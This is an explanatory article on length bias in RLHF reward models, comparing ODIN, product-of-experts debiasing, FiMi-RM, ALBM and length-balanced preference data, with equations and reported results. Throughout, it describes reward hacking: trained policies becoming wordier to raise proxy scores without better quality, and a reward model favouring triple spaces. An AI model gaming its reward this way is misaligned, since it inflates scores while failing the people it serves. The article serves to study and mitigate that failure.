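# Removing known biases from reward models: ODIN, length-balanced preference data and causal regularisation compared

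## Reward models and the length bias

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers train it on comparisons in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. They then use the scores to train a language model or to choose among its answers, since no human could read them all. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it was used to train ChatGPT and many other assistants.

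A reward model learns whatever separates preferred answers from rejected ones in its training comparisons, and some of that has little to do with quality. Longer answers tend to win, so reward models tend to score long answers highly, and language models trained against them get wordier. Several fixes target biases like this one, which a designer can name before training starts. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model a second output to capture the effect of length. Other groups rebuild the preference data so that length no longer predicts the winner, or use causal regularisation, which adds a penalty during training whenever the score depends on a property it should ignore. It is harder than it looks to establish whether any of these fixes makes the resulting language model better, partly because length is sometimes a real sign of quality.

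### From comparisons to a score

The training data are triples: a prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. Chen and colleagues follow the usual recipe. They start from a language model already fine-tuned on example answers and attach one new linear layer, which turns the model's representation of the whole text into a single number $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons in which the chance that a rater picks $y_w$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

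$$P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 is a coin flip, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the chosen answer sits 1 ahead and 1.31 if it sits 1 behind.

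This loss does not depend on why an answer won. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, however many one collects, so a property that matters and one that merely correlates with it can look identical in the data.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) examines 3,200 pairs of answers from OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-written answers with human rankings. The chosen answer was longer in 1,894 pairs and shorter in 1,083, and the other 223 pairs differed by fewer than ten words. A reward model whose only input was which answer was longer would get 64% of the pairs that differed by at least ten words right. Its loss on those pairs would be lowest when it scored the longer answer 0.56 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 1,894/1,083.

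### Putting the score to work

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the language model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This changes no weights, and a larger N selects more strongly for a high score. If the score depended only on length and increased with it, best-of-16 would return the longest of the sixteen answers.

The heavier use is training. The language model in training, called the policy $\pi$, writes answers, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scores well. A penalty ties it to the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model from which it started:

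$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{\star}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

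So optimisation multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor exponential in its score, then rescales the results to sum to one. For the reward model that depends only on length, with $\beta = 0.1$, a score gap of 0.56 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{5.6}$, or roughly 270. A majority of less than two to one among raters becomes a near certainty in the policy. This example is simplified, since real reward models depend on more than length and real training runs need not reach the optimum, but it shows why a mild bias in the data can matter a lot after training.

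Raising $\beta$ is an obvious remedy but not a very good one. Chen and colleagues found that a larger $\beta$ limits length, but the policy then stays close to its starting point and scores worse with the judge. Under the formula, doubling every reward score also has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies.

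### Proxy reward, true reward and spurious axes

The reward model's score is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, the quality developers want, which nobody can compute directly. Experiments use human verdicts, a judge model or accuracy on questions with known answers instead. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy reward without raising the true reward. With enough optimisation, the true reward can even start to fall as the proxy rises, which is called overoptimisation.

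A spurious axis is a measurable property of answers that the proxy rewards although it does not itself make an answer better. Lamparth and colleagues define this more precisely, calling a feature spurious if the average true reward does not vary with it when the prompt and every other feature on the list are held fixed. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the list and on the collection of answers used for the average.

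Designers can anticipate length bias, so they can specify token count before training and then penalise it, balance it or subtract it. Many other biases are not anticipated. In a 2026 audit that Lamparth and colleagues recount, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that a released reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between the words. Presumably nobody had anticipated this bias, and a method that requires designers to specify the bias in advance could remove it only by luck.

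### Why length is the standard case

Researchers focus on length bias partly because tokens are easy to count, whereas measuring flattery or misplaced confidence takes another model or a careful human. They also focus on it because it appears at every stage of the pipeline.

Length bias appears in both preference data and reward models. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. They also had GPT-4 answer the same questions concisely, normally and in detail, and scored the answers with ten public reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise answers the lowest.

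Language models used as judges also have a length bias. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline with a copy of itself that had one extra line in its prompt. The copy won 64.3% of comparisons when told to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise.

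Policies trained with these reward models learn the length bias too. Chen and colleagues call verbosity the most common pattern of reward hacking in practice, and Singhal and colleagues argued in 2023 that longer output accounted for much of RLHF's reported improvement. The effect also occurs without a separate reward model. Hu and colleagues compared TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, and found that average answer length rose by 39% to 45% across the three model sizes.

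### Length is partly informative

Hu and colleagues give good reason to doubt that the preference for length is pure noise that could be removed without loss. They assume that the quality a judge perceives is the sum of two parts, "desirability" and "information mass". Desirability covers things like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. They measure information mass as the conditional entropy of the answer given the prompt. They then vary one part while trying to hold the other constant.

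Pasting GPT-4's answer three times in a row tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate against the single copy fell below 50%. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost. Answers with informative detail won with both machine and human judges. When 25 people who work with language models compared answers with the standard baseline, the concise answers won 10.81% of the time and the detailed ones 61.61%. As GPT-4's answers grew from an average of about 146 words to 708, their win rate rose from 20.7% to 71.2%, but at 913 words it fell to 67.0%.

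These results leave open whether judges also prefer length for its own sake. Information mass rises with word count in ordinary answers, so most of these comparisons change both at once, and an answer repeated three times is off-putting for reasons other than its length. The additive split is an assumption, and the judge is a GPT-4 model from late 2023, so the exact percentages are out of date. I think it is still safe to conclude, without relying on the entropy analysis, that length alone is not enough to win and that raters who reward length are partly rewarding content. Results for the TÜLU 2 models support this. When Hu and colleagues compared answers only with baseline answers of similar length, the gain from DPO shrank, but between 68% and 84% of it remained.

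Yuan and colleagues also argue that many prompts have no single correct length. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" might call for a few sentences or a multi-page document, depending on whether the user is listening to a voice assistant or reading on a laptop. Length is only sometimes a sign of quality, but a correction that removes all of its influence will also remove some of the true reward.

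### Two places to measure a fix

Researchers can test a length-corrected reward model in two ways. The first is to score a fixed set of answers collected in advance, then check whether the score still correlates with length and whether the model still ranks good answers above bad ones. This test takes little compute and is repeatable. The second is to optimise against the corrected score, by best-of-N or by training, and examine the resulting answers.

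The two checks can disagree because optimisation favours high-scoring answers, which may be rare or absent in the test set. The optimised policy also depends on the scale of the scores, which rankings on fixed data don't measure. In an experiment cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with graded amounts of label noise, optimised a policy against each, and compared the outcomes with accuracy on RewardBench, a standard fixed test. The rank correlation was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy on fixed data is therefore a useful predictor, but reward models with similar accuracy led to substantially different policies.

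### The length-controlled win rate

Evaluating the policy's own answers brings back the original problem, because the judge may also favour length. The usual workaround is the length-controlled win rate of Dubois and colleagues, which estimates how often a model would beat the baseline if both gave answers of the same length. *SP^2DPO* (2026) still reports it beside the raw win rate.

Dubois and colleagues leave the judge alone and fit a logistic regression to its verdicts afterwards. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, the predicted chance that $m$ wins is

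$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\big(\Delta_{\text{len}}/s\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

where $\Delta_{\text{len}}$ is the difference in length and $s$ its standard deviation. The tanh flattens out, so each further stretch of text counts for less. Once they have fitted the coefficients, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted chances over all the instructions.

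This narrows the range over which prompting alone can move the baseline model's score, from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the p-value for the improvement was 0.07.

The length-controlled win rate also still depends on length. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits, then varied only the limit in the prompt. This one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. The original model scored 22.9% and the fine-tuned one 26.5% with no limit stated, so the choice of limit moved the figure more than the fine-tuning did. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a very tight limit forces the model to leave out content. Still, a difference of two or three points between two methods whose answers differ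 in length is weak evidence that either is better.

Deliberate gaming can distort the results more. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's at about the same length. The regression then attributed the losses to the short answers, raising the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9% after length control. A mild penalty on the length coefficient reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%. A similar problem arises without gaming when a model's answers are all long or all short. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the regression needs both long and short answers to estimate the effect of length, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this.

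Hu and colleagues go further and argue that the length-controlled win rate differs greatly from human judgement. For GPT-4's concise answers it was 35.16%, while the win rate among human judges was 10.81%. That comparison is not quite fair, because the human figure includes the effect of length on people's preferences, which the controlled figure is meant to exclude. In the same study, people also compared the answers with baseline answers from the same 200-word band. The concise answers won 29.56% of those comparisons, which is much closer to the controlled estimate. The estimate was further from human judgement for answers that GPT-4 wrote under a prompt asking for relevance, logic and detail at once. It was 49.37% for these answers, while people comparing answers of similar length gave them 58.88%.

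## ODIN and other reward models with a separate output for length

One of ODIN's two outputs fits the part of the preference data that length explains. After training, developers discard this output and use the other to train the policy.

### Two heads and three losses

Chen and colleagues widen the reward model's final linear layer so that it produces two numbers from the same features instead of one. The quality head, with weights $W_Q$, gives a score $r^Q$, and the length head, with weights $W_L$, gives a score $r^L$. The ranking loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the sum of the two:

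$$\mathcal{L}^R = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(r^Q(x,y_w)+r^L(x,y_w)-r^Q(x,y_l)-r^L(x,y_l)\Big)\Big]$$

This loss alone gives length no reason to end up in one head rather than the other. A length loss does that job:

$$\mathcal{L}^L = \big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. ODIN estimates the correlation for each batch, pooling the answers from all the GPUs. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with length.

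One could apply the first half of this penalty to an ordinary reward model with no length head. But the model would still have to predict choices that raters made because of length, so training would push it to find and reward some other feature associated with length. With a length head, the sum of the two heads' outputs can already predict those choices, so training should push the quality head towards such features less.

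The third term, the orthogonality loss $\mathcal{L}^O = |W_Q W_L^{\top}|$, pushes the two heads' weight vectors to be perpendicular, so that the heads use different directions in the feature space. Perpendicular weights don't guarantee uncorrelated scores, because the features may be correlated, so this term can only supplement the length loss.

Setting $W_Q = 0$ would satisfy both penalties but make the quality head, the part that developers keep, useless. Every answer would get a quality score of zero, so the score would have no correlation with length, and the product $W_Q W_L^{\top}$ would also be zero. The length head would then make all the predictions. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues use weight normalisation, which rescales each head's weights before the model computes scores or losses, so the quality head's weights cannot shrink to zero.

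The full objective is the ranking loss plus the orthogonality loss and the length losses for the chosen and rejected answers. Chen and colleagues set the weight on each added loss to 1 without much tuning. During reinforcement learning, only $r^Q$ scores the policy's answers.

### Near-zero correlation, but still a preference for longer answers

Chen and colleagues trained ODIN and an ordinary reward model from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model based on Llama 2. The data were 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant. On the held-out test set, where raters had chosen the longer answer in 66% of pairs, *ODIN* reports the following:

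| Reward model | Pearson correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, chosen answer longer | Accuracy, chosen answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without orthogonality loss | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

Two rank correlations, which compare orderings instead of values, also fell from 0.34 and 0.42 to less than 0.01. So the correlation with length nearly disappeared, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Most of the change came from the length loss.

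The last two columns are much less favourable to ODIN. When raters preferred the shorter answer, ODIN's quality score agreed with them 45.4% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs. Combined with that share, the accuracies imply that the ordinary reward model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs and ODIN did so in about 73%. A reward model that was 69% accurate on both kinds of pair would score the longer answer higher in about 56%.

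This is compatible with a correlation near zero because the correlation is calculated across answers to different prompts, whereas accuracy is measured on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 20 and 40 tokens, another has answers of 400 and 420, and a reward model gives 1.0 to the shorter answer and 1.5 to the longer one for each prompt. The longer answer to each prompt scores higher, but the correlation between score and length across all four answers is only 0.05.

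The training penalty has the same weakness. ODIN computes it over the chosen answers in a batch and then over the rejected ones, so it mostly compares answers to different prompts. A reward model can therefore reduce the correlation between score and length by lowering the scores of all answers to prompts that tend to draw long ones. This wouldn't change the ranking loss, which depends only on score gaps within a prompt. It wouldn't change the optimal policy either, because a constant added to the score of every answer to a prompt cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Chen and colleagues don't test for this, so it's unclear how much of ODIN's low correlation comes from such shifts. But the figures above show that the low correlation doesn't establish that the preference for longer answers has gone.

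Some of the remaining preference for longer answers may be legitimate, since they often contain more information. The quality head may also have learned to reward detail, lists or other features common in longer answers, rather than length itself. Accuracy on the two kinds of pair can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How the trained policies compared

A reward model with an imperfect score could still lead to better policies, and Chen and colleagues treat the policies as the main test. They trained Vicuna-7B on 7,494 prompts with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax. ReMax saves memory by replacing PPO's network for predicting rewards with a comparison between each sampled answer and the policy's most likely answer.

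GPT-4 then compared each policy with the original Vicuna-7B on 300 open-ended prompts from the LIMA test set, judging every pair in both orders. The win score is

$$50 + 100 \times \frac{n_{\text{win}} - n_{\text{lose}}}{n}$$

so 50 means parity, and a policy that won half its comparisons, tied 30% and lost 20% would score 80.

Because GPT-4 may itself favour longer answers, Chen and colleagues compared the methods' scores at equal answer lengths. They trained many policies per method with different hyperparameters, plotted each policy's win score against its average answer length, and compared the upper edges of the plots, or Pareto fronts. ODIN's front was above the ordinary reward model's at every length from 210 tokens up, under both PPO and ReMax. The original Vicuna-7B's answers averaged 220 tokens.

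The upper edge of a plot favours lucky runs, so a method with more runs has an advantage. Here that should have helped the ordinary reward model, which had a larger search and could also use reward clipping and length penalties. ODIN still did better, which makes the result more convincing. But comparing policies at equal length shows only that ODIN's were better for their length, not how long a policy's answers will be when nobody selects it for length.

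Tuning the reinforcement learning helped less predictably. Limiting the size of each PPO update more strictly raised the front by around 2.5 points without reward clipping, but the pattern was more complicated with it. Clipping very high rewards could help at the right threshold, but too tight a threshold hindered learning. Training on more samples from older versions of the policy made answers longer, which Chen and colleagues found surprising.

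The most direct alternative to ODIN is a length penalty, which subtracts $\alpha L(y)$ from the reward. Removing the linear correlation entirely would require $\alpha = \mathrm{Cov}(r,L)/\mathrm{Var}(L)$, but this ratio shifts as the policy's answers change during training, so Chen and colleagues tried several constant values. The penalty raised the front under both algorithms, but less than ODIN did, though they ran fewer experiments with it. They suggest that a linear penalty can remove only linear correlation, whereas ODIN's rank correlations also vanished. That may be part of the reason, but those rank correlations also pool answers to different prompts. ODIN also learns its decorrelation from a fixed dataset, so the correlation need not stay at zero on answers the policy writes later.

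People also preferred ODIN's policies to those trained with a length penalty. The study made five comparisons, each between policies with similar average lengths, from 230 to 260 tokens. Eight college students each rated 90 samples, with 60 prompts per comparison and at least three ratings per sample. They preferred ODIN's policies in all five comparisons, most clearly at 260 tokens. Each comparison had only about 144 ratings, so the consistent preference for ODIN is more informative than the size of any one margin.

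Scores on standard benchmarks changed little. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Vicuna-7B scored 32.7%, the ODIN policy averaging 230 tokens scored 34.6%, and the ordinary policy of the same length scored 33.9%. Chen and colleagues write that ODIN's policies could do better at every length, but at 260 tokens the ordinary policy was slightly ahead on two of the four benchmarks, BBH and MMLU. All these results come from one 7B model in early 2024. Later re-implementations by other groups gave mixed results.

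### Why a designer has to name the bias

Chen and colleagues state that ODIN requires separate supervision for every component of the reward except one. Token counts supervise the length head, and the quality head learns the rest of the reward. To explain this requirement, they cite an impossibility result by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

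A disentangled representation is one in which each learned coordinate follows a single underlying factor of the data, such as the position or colour of an object in an image. Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee such a representation from unlabelled data alone. The idea is easiest to follow with two independent factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Define two new factors:

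$$z_1' = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These mixed factors are also independent standard normals, though each one combines both of the original factors. Either set could have generated the images with the same distribution. A representation that separates the original factors must entangle the mixed ones, and the images contain no evidence about which set is the real one.

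The theorem extends this beyond normal distributions. For any two or more independent factors with a density, there are infinitely many reversible transformations that make every new factor depend on every old one but leave the overall distribution unchanged. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the result holds even with infinitely many samples, so more data wouldn't help.

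Under the theorem, methods that build in assumptions about the data, known as inductive biases, may still work if real data fit those assumptions. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven image datasets. They found no reliable way to identify good models without labels, and random seeds and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

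ODIN isn't a direct case of the theorem, which concerns unlabelled data, because a reward model has preference labels. But a simpler version of the problem does apply. For any function $h(x,y)$ at all,

$$\big(r^Q + h\big) + \big(r^L - h\big) = r^Q + r^L$$

Moving $h$ from one head to the other leaves the ranking loss unchanged, so preference labels can determine the sum of the two heads' outputs but not how it is divided between them. Token counts tie the length head to length, but the quality head has no comparable measure of quality. It learns everything that helps predict preferences and doesn't correlate with token count, including any bias the designer hasn't thought of. If winning answers happened to have triple spaces between words, nothing in ODIN's training would stop $r^Q$ from rewarding them.

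In principle, the same design could handle several biases. It would need one extra head for each bias and a measurement of each corresponding property for every training answer. Chen and colleagues tested only length and left other kinds of reward hacking to future work.

### Using a small model to absorb the bias

An earlier method tried to remove length bias without measuring length. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models together as a "product of experts", which multiplies their outputs to predict which answer the raters chose. The main expert has about 7 billion parameters, while the bias-only expert has 560 million and a higher learning rate. The method also adds random noise to the bias-only expert's token embeddings, the vectors that represent the text. Only the main expert scores answers during PPO.

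Shen and colleagues rely on an inductive bias rather than token counts. A small model that learns quickly from blurred text should pick up crude patterns like length, leaving the main expert to learn patterns that require understanding. This could be an advantage for biases that are hard to measure. But nothing specifies which patterns the small expert should absorb, and some of them may be real signs of quality.

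An experiment with different sizes of bias-only expert suggests that this matters. With 560 million parameters, the expert predicted 56.4% of the raters' choices, and with 7.1 billion it predicted 66.7%. In a large subset of the same preference data, the chosen answer was longer in about 58% of test pairs (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*). The smallest expert therefore did about as well as always picking the longer answer, while the largest must have learned much more than length.

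There is more direct evidence that the small, bias-only expert captures length. Shen and colleagues trained one policy with this expert as its only reward, starting from Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA. The trained policy's answers averaged 684 tokens, almost the same as the 689 produced with an ordinary reward model and far above the starting average of 513. A separate reward model built on GPT-J scored those answers lower on average than the starting model's, at 0.148 against 0.191. So optimising for the bias-only expert made answers longer without any apparent gain in quality.

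The main expert, however, kept much of the bias. Its rank correlation with length was 0.24 in both versions, down from 0.39 for an ordinary reward model with BLOOMZ but only from 0.26 with LLaMA. Alpaca's answers still grew after training with the main expert, to an average of 586 tokens, but by less than half as much as before. Human raters gave this policy a 57.5% win rate against ordinary PPO, counting ties as half a win, on what Shen and colleagues describe as a limited number of samples. The researchers conclude that the method reduces length bias to some extent but may not eliminate it.

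### Fitting the length bias as a curve

In FiMi-RM, Zhao and colleagues return to explicit token counts but change the assumed shape of the bias. ODIN's penalty uses the correlation between the reward and length itself, so it could miss a relationship that rises and then falls. FiMi-RM first learns the shape of the bias, then trains the reward model to avoid it.

Training begins with an ordinary reward model, which picks up the usual length bias. A tiny second network with about 6,400 parameters then learns to predict that model's rewards from token count alone. Since length is its only input, it can learn nothing except how the reward varies with length. In the last stage, the reward model continues training on the preferences with an added penalty:

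$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BT} + \big|\rho(r, \hat r)\big|$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{BT}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and $\hat r$ is the small network's prediction. The two networks take turns, eight steps each. Without this alternation, the reward model could satisfy the penalty by moving to a different curve that the small network had never fitted.

Zhao and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. For Qwen, the ordinary reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs when the chosen answer was longer and 56.9% when it was shorter. FiMi-RM narrowed the gap, with 73.6% and 65.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.8%. These figures imply that FiMi-RM scores the longer answer higher in about 57% of pairs, close to the 58% in which raters chose it. The version of ODIN that Zhao and colleagues trained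 for comparison narrowed the gap only slightly.

The resulting answers also improved by the length-controlled win rate, measured here against the fine-tuned model from which training began. With Qwen and best-of-8, the rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6%, and average length fell from 638 characters to 543. The rate rose most with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. It went from 58.8% to 67.4%, and average length fell from 1,285 characters to 999. Zhao and colleagues also used each reward model to relabel 8,000 preference pairs for DPO training. FiMi-RM's labels led to a rate of 62.2%, compared with 58.6% for the ordinary reward model's labels, and to answers about 30% shorter.

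On RLHFlow, a broader preference dataset, FiMi-RM raised the length-controlled win rate from 62.0% to 66.6% under best-of-8. Average length fell only from 1,627 characters to 1,595, so shorter responses were not the main reason for the improvement.

The fitted curve bends, with reward rising almost in a straight line up to around 100 tokens, then flattening and sometimes dipping slightly for longer answers. It's much less clear that FiMi-RM works because it models the bend. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line, the best-of-8 rate was still 71.7%, so the linear version achieved most of the gain over the ordinary reward model. The remaining difference of 0.9 points, on 805 instructions, could easily be noise. Polynomial regression did worse than no correction, at 67.1%. The staged training probably matters as well, since joint training gave 71.5%, though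 that gap is also small.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero may be the wrong target for the correlation between reward and length, since length is partly informative.

### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, build their method around that doubt. Like Yuan and colleagues, they argue that the right length depends on the prompt. Their method is called adaptive length bias mitigation, or ALBM. It separates length from quality much as ODIN does, but then adds length back in an amount that depends on the prompt:

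$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r^L(x,y)$$

A third linear head computes the weight $w(x)$ from the prompt alone. It has no labels of its own and learns from the preference comparisons through the ranking loss on the combined score. ALBM uses the same correlation and orthogonality penalties as ODIN, but also gives the quality head and the length head a ranking loss each. This trains each head to predict the raters' choices separately, whereas ODIN trains only their sum to do so. ALBM's additions to ODIN increase the time needed to score an answer by 0.75%.

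Lengthening an answer should bring no reward through $r^L$ in ODIN, because ODIN doesn't use that score to train the policy. ALBM keeps the length head, so the policy can gain reward from longer answers on any prompt where $w(x)$ is positive. The formula sets how steeply reward rises with the length score, but it contains no target length, so it doesn't account for whether an answer is already long enough. Two prompts could receive the same weight even if one needs a three-paragraph answer and the other needs three pages.

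Learning $w(x)$ from comparisons is also difficult because a single choice is weak evidence of what a prompt requires. A rater may pick the longer answer because the prompt calls for detail or because that answer happens to be correct. Bu and colleagues face the same ambiguity when they sort their test data. They call an example "length-sensitive" if the chosen answer was longer and "length-neutral" if it was shorter, so the labels describe the outcome of one comparison rather than the prompt.

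## Building preference data in which length does not predict the winner

Developers can change the comparisons a reward model learns from instead of changing the model or its loss. If the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter one, rewarding length does not help the model predict the winner. Developers can balance the data this way by dropping pairs or generating new ones. They can also add length requirements to the prompts, so that the right length varies between comparisons.

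### Balancing 1,000 pairs

Take 1,000 pairs in which raters chose the longer answer 660 times. As with the OpenAssistant pairs, a reward model that sees only which answer is longer would learn to give the longer one a bonus $w$, equal to the logarithm of the ratio of wins:

$$w = \ln\frac{660}{340} \approx 0.66$$

The simplest remedy is to drop 320 of the 660 pairs at random. That leaves 340 of each kind and brings $w$ to zero, but discards 32% of the data. In general, if the longer answer wins a share $p$ of the pairs, with $p$ above one half, balancing by dropping pairs keeps at most a share $2(1-p)$ of them. Giving each of the 660 pairs a weight of 340/660 would also remove the bonus, without discarding any pairs.

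Both versions multiply the odds that the longer answer wins by 340/660 in every kind of pair, including those where it deserved to win. Suppose the raters had no taste for length at all. In 400 of the pairs the two answers are equally complete, and the longer one wins half the time. In the other 600 the longer answer is more complete and wins 460 times. Random dropping then has the following effect:

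| Pairs | Longer answer wins, before | Longer answer wins, after |
|---|---|---|
| Equally complete | 200 of 400 (50%) | 103 of 303 (34%) |
| Longer answer more complete | 460 of 600 (77%) | 237 of 377 (63%) |
| All | 660 of 1,000 (66%) | 340 of 680 (50%) |

In the balanced data, the shorter of two equally complete answers wins about two-thirds of the time. A reward model that can recognise completeness would learn a penalty of 0.66 for being longer, although the raters had no such preference. A model that can't would learn to ignore length, its only clue to completeness. Balancing is exactly right only if bias is the sole reason longer answers win more often. Since length is partly informative, balancing will tend to remove too much of its effect.

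### Matching the size of the length gap

Even when longer and shorter answers win equally often overall, the size of the length gap can still help predict the winner. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 pairs have a gap of about 20 tokens, and the longer answer wins half of them. The other 500 have a gap of about 200 tokens, and the longer answer wins 410. Randomly dropping pairs that the longer answer won, until longer and shorter answers have 340 wins each, would leave the longer answer winning about 129 of 379 pairs with a small gap and 211 of 301 with a large one. A reward model could still lower its loss by giving extra reward to much longer answers.

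In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) grouped pairs by length difference, in bins ten tokens wide, and balanced the data within them. If the chosen answer was 20 tokens longer than the rejected one more often than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs from the larger group until the two groups were the same size. In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) call the same idea bucket-based length balancing. They developed it for the public chat service ChatGLM, whose reward model was trained on 221,866 human comparisons. They note that finer buckets remove more of the bias. Finer buckets can also require discarding more data, because a surplus of longer winners in one bucket can't offset a surplus of shorter winners in another.

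Hou and colleagues found that they could not eliminate reward biases. Scores still varied widely between prompts and tasks, partly because of differences in style and length, so they subtracted a reference baseline from the reward during PPO. A baseline that is the same for every answer to a prompt can stabilise training, but it leaves in place any preference for longer answers to that prompt.

Equal gaps also don't guarantee that length is useless as a predictor. If 40-token answers beat 20-token ones and 400-token answers beat 420-token ones, the gaps balance exactly, but a reward that rises with length and then falls would get every pair right. The relationship between length and preference can also depend on the prompt. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness comparisons, its correlation with length was about −0.3, perhaps because short answers such as refusals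 are often harmless. A mixture of such data with helpfulness data could look balanced overall, while a reward model learned to favour short answers on one kind of prompt and long answers on the other. Balancing each source separately would avoid this particular problem.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, soften the imbalance instead of removing it. They train a small reward model for each of several aspects of quality, then use these models to pick good training pairs for DPO. Let $f^+$ be the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is at least as long as the rejected one, and $f^-$ the remaining share. When sampling training data for the small models, they replace $f^+$ with

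$$\hat f^+ = \frac{e^{f^+/\tau}}{e^{f^+/\tau}+e^{f^-/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. For the 660/340 example, $\tau = 1$ gives a split of about 58 to 42, which reduces the bonus for the longer answer from 0.66 to 0.32. A very high temperature gives an even split, but a temperature below about 0.48 makes the imbalance worse than it was. Partial balancing might suit a partly informative property like length, though nothing in the formula estimates how much of the imbalance is legitimate.

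Zhang and colleagues combine the sampling with a length penalty inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\rho\,\Delta_{\text{len}}\big)\big]$$

The method subtracts $\rho\,\Delta_{\text{len}}$ from the score gap both in the training loss and after training, where $\Delta_{\text{len}}$ is the chosen answer's length minus the rejected answer's. Because the loss fits this corrected gap to the raters' choices, the corrected gap used after training includes the raters' length bias. A network flexible enough to represent length could reach the same corrected gaps for any value of $\rho$. Any reduction in bias would then have to come from the sampling, or from training that stops short of the optimum.

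### How much of RLHF's gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues turned to balancing after measuring how much RLHF relied on length. They used PPO to train LLaMA-7B models in three settings. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers from StackExchange, with upvotes determining which answer is preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies that a language model wrote under different prompts, such as one with an added instruction to be unhelpful, so the prompts determine which reply is preferred.

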